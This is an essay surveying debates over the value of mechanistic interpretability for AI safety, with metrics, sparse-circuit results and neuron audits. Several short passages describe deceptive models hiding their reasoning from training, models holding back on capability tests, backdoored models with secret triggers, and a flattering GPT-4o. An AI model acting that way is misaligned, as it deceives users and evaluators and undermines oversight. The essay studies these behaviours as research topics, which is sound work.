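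Evan Hubinger replied that he mostly disagreed. Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger thinks the alternatives are even harder. A deceptive model does not have to write out its deception in a form people would recognise. Even if it does, developers would still have to stop the deception, and training the model not to write such things might only teach it to hide them. Interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want.

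That last hope conflicts with Hubinger's own warning about gold coins. Developers who train a model on a tool's readings can't easily trust those readings afterwards, whether the tool reads activations or English. His argument that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability is stronger, because an evaluator can read a model's activations without training on them. When a model fails to build a weapon in a test, it may be incapable of building one or may be holding back, and its answers could look the same either way. In 2023, Hubinger thought this use of interpretability could matter a great deal if evaluations became the main tool for governing AI, which he considered fairly likely.

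### Casper's engineering standard

Stephen Casper had asked for comparisons with other methods six months before Segerie did. Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, wrote *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of 12 posts about the gap between interpretability research and its practical uses, which began with *EIS I* in February 2023. In an early post, Casper uses a parable about two researchers trying to fix a racially biased classifier to argue that a difficult or interesting method deserves no extra credit over a simple one. He warns against judging each kind of tool by a separate standard.

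Casper considers it inadequate to judge an explanation by whether it seems right, and only slightly better to invent a test for the occasion. He wants researchers to show that they can do something an engineer would care about, such as predicting how a model will handle unusual inputs, changing what it does by editing the part their explanation identifies, or replacing it with a simpler program based on what they learned. Suppose a team says it has found the circuit that makes a bank's model reject good applicants. By his standard, the team should be able to edit the circuit and stop the unfair rejections without making the model's other decisions worse. It should also compare the result with that of retraining the model on better data.

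Casper thought mechanistic interpretability did badly by this standard. Researchers tended to choose examples that suited their methods, work on toy problems and rely heavily on expert labour. He saw little point in using deep learning on a problem that a person could solve with a simple program, so he thought that explaining a network that solved one proved little. He therefore set a challenge in which others had to recover the rule that a small network used to label its inputs. Because he had chosen the rule, they could not pick a convenient one.

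He also listed results that engineers could use and asked readers how excited they would be if researchers studying circuits had produced them. One was a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text. Over several months, researchers at the safety group Redwood Research searched for its mistakes, partly with a tool that highlighted influential words, and trained it on them. The share of injuries it missed fell from 2.5 per cent to 0.003 per cent on ordinary examples. But this standard of usefulness can count against any method, including those its supporters like. Segerie was less impressed by the classifier because people trying to fool it with such a tool still needed only 26 minutes per success, up from 13 before the training.

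Casper does not want interpretability research to stop. He thinks that finding deceptive alignment is technically similar to finding a trojan, a hidden fault that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a rare trigger. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he discussed his paper on whether interpretability tools can find trojans. He thinks the field needs this kind of contest.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to contests of this kind. Interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of looking inside a model, while their black-box rivals do not. If the field keeps only the methods that win at the time of the test, it will lose work that produced understanding. This is a good reason not to cancel a young research programme for losing a comparison. But a developer deciding whether to release a model next month has to use the tools that exist, and for that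 decision Casper's standard seems right.

Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, accepts part of the standard but doesn't expect interpretability to outperform other methods yet. Segerie had said he would appreciate a written plan from DeepMind, and Shah replied with his own view. He sees the work mainly as a bet on new "affordances", meaning things that other safety methods could use. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other so that people can judge their claims. Interpretability might let a debater check what its opponent was thinking about and challenge that as well as the stated argument, though Shah isn't sure how much this would add to cross-examination. Interpretability might also identify the fact that a model's decision depends on, which would help testers design a situation that changes the decision. After a serious incident, investigators might use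 it to tell deception from an honest mistake.

Shah wants researchers to try interpretability on practical tasks because the tasks test their understanding. Someone who has misunderstood a model will probably fail to fix it. He had become less excited about working out circuits by hand for small, tidy problems, since such projects mostly reused established techniques. His reply sensibly explains why a company might fund the research, but he gives no evidence that any of these options will be useful.

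### Explaining what tests have already found

Nanda's list included the hope that understanding current models could help people predict future ones. His example was induction heads, components that find an earlier use of the current word and help the model repeat what came next. If a story has already mentioned Professor Okafor, they help the model write "Okafor" when it reaches "Professor" again. Induction heads develop abruptly during training, which Nanda took as a sign that models may gain abilities rapidly.

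Segerie objects that nobody needed interpretability to learn this. Researchers routinely measure a model's errors during training, and they can test when it becomes able to copy a random sequence of words. Interpretability research adds the finding that induction heads appear at the same time. He makes a similar point about grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, learns to handle new ones. Researchers noticed the jump in test results before anyone explained it. Segerie asks whether there are any counterexamples.

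He also mentions the image generator DALL-E 2, which could not spell the words in its pictures. Two months later, another image generator, Imagen, could. He suggests that anyone who wants to know what future systems will do should read the papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The order of events proves less than Segerie implies. People had watched comets for thousands of years before Newton explained their motion, and Edmond Halley then used that explanation to predict when one would return. A theory of grokking would deserve similar credit if someone used it to predict when an untrained network would suddenly start to generalize. Segerie's stronger point is that, as far as he knew, interpretability researchers had not yet made a successful prediction of this kind. One commenter objected that nobody had claimed current tools could do so, which is fair to the researchers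 but means that prediction is still only a hope.

Interpretability has at least produced surprises. Researchers trained a network on sequences of moves from the board game Othello and found that it had built an internal representation of the board and used it to choose its next moves. Some commenters pointed out that several theories of deep learning gave no reason to expect this. One thought the result suggested that language models were more capable than they seemed. Segerie wondered whether the network's ability to play Othello well should have been enough to show that.

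### Ways the research could do harm

Segerie's first worry is that interpretability can create false confidence. He recalls spending five hours on the mathematics of induction heads and feeling that he understood far more than before, a feeling he now finds funny. The same thing can happen to a whole field. Many researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer, until basic checks showed that most of these techniques were misleading. A developer who releases a dangerous model because such a map looked reassuring would have been better off without the map.

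In a later review of his post, Segerie relayed two examples from Casper. One was a viral claim that researchers would solve interpretability and so make models safe. The other was a policy memo that dismissed advocates of AI safety by claiming that researchers had already solved interpretability. These examples show that some people take false comfort from the research, but not how many do or whether any company or government has acted on that comfort.

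He also suspects that some safety research makes the development of powerful AI at large companies look respectable. "Perhaps the main problem" with interpretability, he writes, is that it supports the idea that people must build dangerous AI first and then make it safe. He would rather they did not build it. Richard Ngo particularly disagreed with this passage. Ngo thinks people can design safe networks only by understanding what goes on inside them, and he distrusts any argument for avoiding useful work because it might encourage others to behave badly.

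Another commenter thought Ngo was using "understanding" too loosely. Someone who wants to mass-produce superconductors might like to know how they work, but could have the theory for decades without finding a material that is cheap to make. Similarly, researchers might explain many circuits and still not know how to design a safe model.

The research might also speed up AI development directly. Segerie says the discovery of induction heads had already led to better designs for language models. He also says engineers had made models run faster with a method much like the logit lens, an interpretability technique that reads a model's prediction of the next word partway through its computation. He expected such uses to come more easily than safety uses, because developers can measure speed but have no clear measure of safety. Nate Soares, another safety researcher, urged his colleagues to keep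 private any findings that could significantly advance AI. But the evidence was thin. Segerie quotes Peter Barnett, who had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same laboratory.

Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, counts results like these in the field's favour. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he replies to sceptics who say that interpretability never improves anything. He points out that in 2013 two researchers used a new way of examining image networks to find one of the best image classifiers of the time. He also says that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the usual design for language models. Segerie cites the same discovery as a danger, and he and Potts disagree about whether faster progress in AI is welcome. A critic can't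 easily argue that interpretability is useless and also that it speeds up AI. Segerie avoids the contradiction only by supposing that interpretability findings help people build powerful models more than they help people control them.

### Who could be doing something else

Segerie argued that too many newcomers to AI safety chose interpretability. He cited ARENA, a training programme for people entering the field, where 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on the subject. He added that interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, a safety organisation, drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical ones. Places to study interpretability at SERI MATS, a research training programme, were among the hardest to get, and he had seen rejected applicants become discouraged. He admitted that he had steered too many students towards the field himself, and he was less sure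 that senior researchers had the balance wrong.

Ngo agreed that, on these numbers, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. The organiser of that ARENA course objected that its projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that the initial aim was not to push students towards safety topics at all. He had joined Nanda's training group after the course, and said he had chosen interpretability over a career in finance, not over other safety research. If many newcomers were like him, the popularity of interpretability drew few people away from other safety work. He conceded that the course might have leaned too far towards interpretability. Segerie later welcomed the broader teaching at ARENA, MATS and another programme, ML4Good, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what newcomers study now.

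Segerie would rather have had people work on supporting regulation, testing for dangerous abilities, and publicly demonstrating what AI can do. He argues that even perfect interpretability would leave many dangers in place. People understand exactly how atomic bombs work and have still come close to nuclear war several times. By his count, at least half the dangers on a list from the Center for AI Safety do not directly involve deception. He thinks enough coordination between companies and governments would ensure humanity's survival, but no amount of interpretability would.

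Ngo complained that Segerie had mostly asserted the value of these alternatives without arguing for it. Shah pointed out that two of the complaints, that interpretability could help people build more powerful AI and that a model might learn to fool it, apply to almost any method of making a model safe. He suggested that the post should have been called "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely accepted this. He thought that most technical safety work mattered less than governance, and he had picked interpretability partly because it was a narrower topic to criticize. His argument about opportunity cost is therefore a poor guide for someone choosing between two technical projects.

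### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

Ngo mainly objected to asking for theories of impact at all. He argued that nobody could have foreseen the uses of electricity, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thinks safety researchers spend too much time working backwards from the outcome they want, and should spend more time pursuing lines of research that give them useful feedback. He thinks interpretability is the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this is reason enough to pursue it.

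"This proves too much," Segerie answered. People could defend any line of research by saying that its uses are impossible to foresee, so the particular plans and their difficulties still need examining. Ngo then proposed judging a field by whether it has deep problems and fascinating phenomena, and whether researchers quickly find out when they are wrong. He thought interpretability met all these criteria, and that a stricter test would have ruled out almost all great science.

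Casper sided with Segerie. He said everyone agrees that it would be good to understand neural networks, but that doesn't mean current research is getting there in a way that will help with safety any time soon. People had been making similar promises for more than seven years, and he did not think the results matched the effort. Ngo's test partly answers Segerie because it excludes some research. It is much less help in judging how many people should work on interpretability, or whether they will finish in time.

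Some critics doubt that researchers will ever gain the understanding of AI models that interpretability aims for. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, which people cannot usefully explain by breaking them down into simple mechanisms. They propose starting instead with large-scale patterns in a model's behaviour and representations.

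Potts responds to a similar objection, that explanations of complex systems become too complicated to use. He replies that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be much easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Some sceptics see AI as engineering that can do without theory, and Potts replies that structural engineers need models of wind. Others cite the "bitter lesson", a claim by the AI researcher Rich Sutton that simple methods with more computing power always beat systems built around human knowledge. Potts answers that careful study can also help simple methods scale. For example, researchers who examined how models keep track of word order found better ways to do it, which helped later models read much longer texts.

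Potts has no such answer for people who say that interpretability isn't making AI safer. In August 2025 he wrote that it had "not really come close to achieving this goal yet". His example was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit or any activations responsible. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. He calls interpretability one of his favourite subjects, but advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety".

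### What Segerie took back

About a year and a half after his post, Segerie reviewed it and estimated how likely each claim was to have been right.

| Claim from 2023 | His later estimate that it was right |
|---|---|
| Interpretability does not predict future systems well | Over 90% |
| Newcomers should spread out across more kinds of work | Over 90% |
| Interpretability gives a false sense of control | 70–90% |
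| Whatever the job, other methods probably do it better | 30–70% |
| Auditing for deception is out of reach | 30–70% |
| Interpretability already helps make AI more capable | 30–70% |
| Successful safety tools would also make AI more capable | 10–30% |
| The world is too uncoordinated for researchers to publish their findings | Under 10% |

He had largely dropped the argument that interpretability would speed up AI. It had not sped up AI much, and he thought researchers would find it easier to remove abilities from a model than to add them. He still wouldn't be very surprised if interpretability led to a new kind of AI that needs much less data. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and so had simple probes that picked out models trained to misbehave on a secret signal. He also regretted being uncharitable about the value of scientific understanding.

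In 2023, Segerie argued that people learn from game-playing programs by watching them play, and that looking inside had taught nobody anything new. Researchers then extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to expert players, who found them useful. In a smaller concession, Segerie called their paper very cool, but he expected future AI systems to explain such ideas themselves.

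Segerie's priorities had not changed. He thought that companies' published safety policies had reduced risk much more than their interpretability research, and he had helped to found a French centre for AI safety to work on the alternatives he preferred. He still believed that other methods usually worked better, and said he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat the older ones at a practical task on a realistic model. Yet the same review cites a possible exception. A group called Sieve claimed that sparse autoencoders had controlled a model better than other techniques in a real programming product, where prompts often ran to more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and models ignored their instructions.

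## Measurements of how much of a network has been explained

Estimates of how much people understand about neural networks differ enormously. Jacob Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety. He wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article about Nick Cammarata. Cammarata had estimated that about 90 per cent of the units he examined in a large language model have one main job. Both men could be right, because sensibly labelling a network's parts falls far short of explaining what the whole network does.

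Researchers can easily label part of a network, but checking the label is hard, so they test their explanations by substitution. They replace part of the network with what should be there according to their explanation, run the network again and measure how much of its performance remains. If the explanation leaves out nothing important, the network should perform almost as well as before.

### Removing parts and replacing them

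The simplest substitution is ablation, which means switching a component off. Researchers can set its activation to zero, but later layers may never have received a zero from that component during training. They may then fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if they have lost no useful information. Mean ablation reduces this problem by setting the activation to its average over many texts.

Researchers can use ablation to test whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. If they freeze the circuit at its average activations and the behaviour breaks down, the circuit is necessary. If they freeze the rest of the network instead and the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. The second result depends on which texts they average over. Suppose the task is to choose between two names, and researchers average only over sentences that contain two names. The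 frozen parts will still carry the information that a name is likely to come next, so the circuit does not have to compute it. Averaging over ordinary text removes this information and makes the test harder to pass.

Mean ablation can show that researchers have found the right components, but not that they have described them correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests the description. Suppose researchers claim that a component registers only whether the previous word was a name. Its activation after "Mary" should then work just as well after "John". To test this, they replace the component's activation with one from another text in which the previous word was also a name. At the same time, they replace the activations of components that supposedly don't matter with ones from randomly chosen texts. If the network performs much worse, the explanation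 left out something the network was using, such as which name it was.

A stricter test uses only the written explanation of a feature. A person or an AI model reads it and predicts how active the feature will be on each word, and researchers replace the network's real activations with those predictions. Vague explanations do badly on this test because they don't indicate how strong an activation should be.

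With a sparse autoencoder, the replacement is the autoencoder's own rebuilt version of the activations. If *a* is the original set and *â* is the rebuilt one, then the reconstruction error is

*ε* = *a* − *â*

Researchers run the network up to the layer they are studying, replace *a* with *â* and let the later layers finish the computation without the error *ε*. A larger dictionary of features may shrink the error. However, the forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that the idea of a complete dictionary rests on the assumption that the whole computation consists of features people can interpret. If some of it does not, part of the error will remain however large the dictionary becomes.

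### How 97.5 per cent can mean a much weaker model

Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A lower loss is better. They often report the result of a substitution as the share of the loss recovered:

share recovered = (*L*ablated − *L*replaced) / (*L*ablated − *L*original)

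A hypothetical model has a loss of 2.0. Setting one layer's activations to zero wrecks the model and raises its loss to 10. Replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction instead gives a loss of 2.2. The reconstruction therefore avoids 7.8 of the 8 points of loss that zeroing adds, or 97.5 per cent, which sounds as if hardly anything is missing.

The score is high mainly because the wrecked model is so bad. A more useful comparison is with an intact model that has a loss of 2.2. Loss falls more and more slowly as developers use more computing power for training. Suppose it follows the curve

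*L* = 1.7 + *kC*^−0.15

where *C* is the amount of computing power and *k* is a constant. This is roughly the shape that DeepMind researchers found in 2022 in their work on a model called Chinchilla. The original model is 0.3 above the floor of 1.7, and the altered one is 0.5 above it. To get from 0.5 to 0.3, developers would need (0.5/0.3)^(1/0.15) times as much computing power, or about 30 times. So an explanation that recovers 97.5 per cent of the loss may leave a model no better than one trained with a thirtieth of the computing power.

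These numbers are invented, but *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) made a similar estimate for real models. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a language model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the original's computing power. That loss came from replacing a single layer, and studying a circuit requires replacing several. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, mostly agreed and said that comparisons with a zeroed layer give "misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda thought the claim seemed true but warned that any conversion into computing power is rough, because the right curve for a given model is hard to find. He still guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful.

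The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across predictions. In the invented example, the loss could have risen by 0.2 because every prediction became slightly worse. It would rise by the same amount if 98 per cent of the predictions stayed the same and, in the other 2 per cent, the model gave the right word a probability about 22,000 times lower. An explanation could do equally badly on a behaviour that affects only one word in a million, and the share recovered would fall by only about a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

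Sparse autoencoders can score respectably on the usual summary measures even when researchers train them on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore does not prove that the features reflect something the network learned.

### From two dozen attention heads to a dozen nodes

Explanations from 2022 were either complicated or clearly incomplete. Gao's essay of December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, describes the circuit that picks the right name (the indirect object) to finish a sentence in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2. The circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information from one word to another. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and its discoverers did not try to explain the layers of neurons. Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to induction,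 the copying behaviour that Nanda had hoped would help people predict future models. Redwood's explanation recovered 86 per cent of the loss in a two-layer model. The 14 per cent gap was not encouraging, because the model was so small and induction was among the best-understood behaviours in the field.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later tried to get simpler explanations by training simpler networks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes their language models, in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

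The researchers trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 small tasks in which a model had to choose between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the model frozen at its average values over the training data. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. They were also necessary, since freezing the few parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task.

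One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When it is time to close the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which indicates the mark's type.

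Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model does the task, but they also counted all the connections of the circuit's main components and found 41, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 presumably matter for something else, so explaining this task does not fully explain the components that carry it out. When the researchers checked those components on all the training data, some kept exactly the same meaning and others did not.

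Another circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, distinguishes a plain list from a list inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over everything the model has read so far, and treats a high average as a sign of nesting. The researchers expected this method to fail on long lists, because two opening brackets in ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give 0.02, which the circuit would treat as no nesting. When they tested long lists, the model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

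Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained in 2023 that he knew of no successful prediction from interpretability. This is a small one, about how an existing model fails on longer inputs. It does not cover the abilities of future models, which Nanda's list had included as something interpretability would help predict. But it meets Segerie's main demand, because the researchers learned something from the circuit that they had not already seen in the model's behaviour.

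The method is seriously limited because it requires developers to train a new model and does not explain the one they already have. Sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. Sparser models were easier to read but less capable. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, though the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

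They did have a preliminary idea for explaining existing models. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other at every layer. If the two models can swap activations partway through a computation and still give the same answers, then the sparse model, which is easier to read, may help explain the ordinary one. This has the same problem as a sparse autoencoder, because whatever the bridges fail to translate stays unexplained.

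A circuit shows what a weight does in one task. A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined whether researchers could explain what a single weight does across all the training data. They could for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary models. They also counted the zeros as explained, because a zero contributes nothing. That is reasonable, but it makes high totals for the whole model easy to reach. If 99.9 per cent of the weights are zero, researchers can count 99.9 per cent of the model as explained without understanding any of the nonzero weights.

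Even a very small network can be hard to explain. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each that it described as "uninterpreted". The models had not been trained to be legible, and even specialists could not yet fully explain them. A full explanation may still be possible, but AlgZoo is a useful check on claims about systems with billions of parameters, because researchers who study models this small can't blame their difficulties on a lack of computing power or access.

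### Cammarata's audit of neurons

Cammarata thinks that ordinary networks are already fairly legible if people look at the neurons themselves. The field had turned to sparse autoencoders because of the opposite view. Anthropic (2023) had concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. In that study, a rater scored neurons from a small language model, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI interpreted only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, even by its most generous measure.

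Part of Cammarata's new case comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He now reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret with later improvements to the network's layout, even though its size and training data stay the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, the smallest networks should have packed unrelated concepts together for lack of room, but he found that their neurons covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for several kinds of car. This is better evidence than his reinterpretation of a single neuron, because the two theories predict different results. However, he also judged which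 neurons made sense himself.

His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect one thing and then, as training continues, other things related to it. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it mixed unrelated things. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of the essay, quotes another example, in which a neuron in an advanced language model fired on "pr", on some web addresses in scrambled-looking code and on some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both.

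#### Poles and main jobs

Cammarata's headline estimate concerns "neuron poles". In many recent language models, a neuron computes its activation by multiplying two numbers:

activation = Swish(*g*) × *u*

Both *g* and *u* are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. The Swish function stays close to zero when *g* is very negative, so *g* works like a gate. When the gate is open, *u* can make the activation strongly positive or strongly negative, and these two extremes are the neuron's poles. The poles can respond to different things, such as recipes at the positive pole and legal contracts at the negative one. An auditor might count this as one neuron that responds to two unrelated things, or as two poles that each respond to one.

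A pole has one main job if a single idea covers what it strongly responds to, allowing for related offshoots. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether these belong to the same job depends on how weak an activation the auditor considers and how broad an idea can be before it counts as two.

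In preliminary audits of the openly available language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata says that the figures depend on the thresholds and that he included them partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. His tool looked only at the text before the point where a neuron fired, so it wrongly marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to follow. When he examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 per cent seemed not to be arbitrary mixtures.

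Re-examining only the apparent failures can raise the score but not lower it, so the neurons that passed need the same scrutiny. People are also good at finding a theme in almost any collection of examples, especially with an AI model's help. A better test of a description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do on text that wasn't used to write the description.

#### Why 1.7 per cent did not become 90

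The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not like-for-like, as Mowshowitz, who admires the work, points out. The earlier figure is for whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model, while the newer one is for poles. The tools had also improved in the meantime, and the researchers changed what they counted as success.

Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now thinks that about 70 per cent of its neurons have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reported. He based this on a random sample of 500 of the network's 307,200 neurons, which is enough to estimate the percentage to within about four points either way, if his judgements are right. So most of the apparent rise, from 1.7 to 70 per cent, occurred in a network that had not changed. Better tools may account for much of it, and a more generous standard for the rest. Separating the two would require applying the same standard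 to both sets of explanations.

#### Objections and checks

Nanda thought the essay's standard for a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked to him as if they had more than one meaning, according to IBTimes UK. Christopher Potts called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier, *Media Monitor* reports. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the famous neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

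Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI. One employee, who posts as roon, thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had been talking to Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. That doesn't make the praise insincere, but it came mostly from people outside interpretability. One observer whom Mowshowitz quotes said that interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought the essay was merely fine. Dean Ball, another enthusiast at OpenAI, was more careful. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons and wrong about the implications.

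A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and answered part of the criticism. The group, which is at Goodfire and includes Cammarata, studied a different Qwen model and tested whether descriptions of neurons could be used to make correct predictions. An AI model that had read a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a description as crude as "American places" would probably be enough to tell passages about Colorado from random text, though not from passages about Utah.

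Their simulation test is more demanding. The researchers ablated a neuron and measured the damage, then replaced its strong activations with values that an AI model had predicted from the neuron's description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could fix, which is much better evidence than a label that merely seems right. However, the figure concerns damage from ablating a neuron. It does not show how well a network would work if researchers replaced all its neurons with their descriptions at once, since small errors in one layer would become inputs to the next.

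Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. People could therefore concentrate on the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. But on the curve from the earlier example, a rise of that size, from 2.0 to about 2.06, would make a model only as good as one trained with roughly a third of the computing power. The weak activations therefore contribute to the model's performance, and an average over ordinary text does not show whether any of that contribution matters for safety. The researchers themselves say that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings.

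Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, then checked the idea differently. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model helps produce the word "John" in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospels. The mixture of topics looks arbitrary without that shared output, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

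Their result supports Cammarata's claim that neurons rarely mix things arbitrarily, and it carries extra weight because they work outside Goodfire and used a different method. They also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons tend to represent related concepts, so a person can make sense of them, but a complete explanation of one fact may still be long. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

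All these results depend on the text that researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) praises both Goodfire publications but notes that people originally wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate problems that arise when a model encounters something new. A neuron with one clear function on a sample of ordinary text may do something else on an input outside that sample. This may hardly matter for a shopping assistant, but it matters a great deal to anyone worried that a model will behave differently in a situation it has never encountered.

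### Gao's case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that researchers should keep trying to understand networks fully, at a time when some of them were turning to more immediate uses. He does not claim that the field is close to this goal. He compares two ways of finding a fault in a program. A programmer can print a few values as the program runs and guess from those what is going wrong, but each attempt gives only a little information, and the resulting picture may be misleading. With a debugger, which can pause the program and show its internal state, the programmer may suddenly see that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that tests of a model's behaviour resemble the printed values. They are least helpful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model could be either honest or scheming.

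Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's models. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works has no idea when it will break again, but developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model makes it fail. He says that many of the more practical methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

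His case depends on whether the field can tell when it is making progress. He thinks it can, because researchers have tests that they are nowhere near passing. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests that he and his colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and hope to move to stronger ones over time. He considers the test used for the sparse circuits, for example, slightly stronger than the one for the 2022 circuit, because it uses averages from all the training data, but still weaker than full causal scrubbing. Neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models were much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team isolated.

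Gao admits that this creates a bad incentive. A researcher who passes a stricter test may get a result that looks no more impressive than an older one, and few people want to publish that. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour. His next target is a fully interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, and he hopes studying it would help people build an interpretable GPT-2.

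One commenter replied that full human understanding is unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. Gao might answer that people need only be able to investigate any particular question, given enough time. The commenter did not think this helped, because being certain of one answer requires showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes it wrong, which again requires knowing the whole model.

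The remaining hope is that good but imperfect arguments about a model's internals would still be more reliable than other safety methods. The commenter had become less optimistic about this and mentioned two practical obstacles. In self-repair, other components compensate when researchers switch one off, so an important component can look unimportant in an ablation test. Negative heads push against the answer the model eventually gives, so researchers who find only the parts that support an answer will misjudge how the model reached it. The commenter also wondered why anyone would still call the work ambitious after giving up on full understanding.

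The two sides disagree more about what to promise than about what to do. The commenter likes most of the projects that Gao describes and thinks they are more likely than other work to remain useful for very different AI systems. Another reader defended the ambition of deeper understanding. If developers repeatedly act on a warning signal from a partial tool, they may teach the model to avoid the signal, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. That reader considered a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. This standard is fair for a science but offers little to a developer who must decide sooner.

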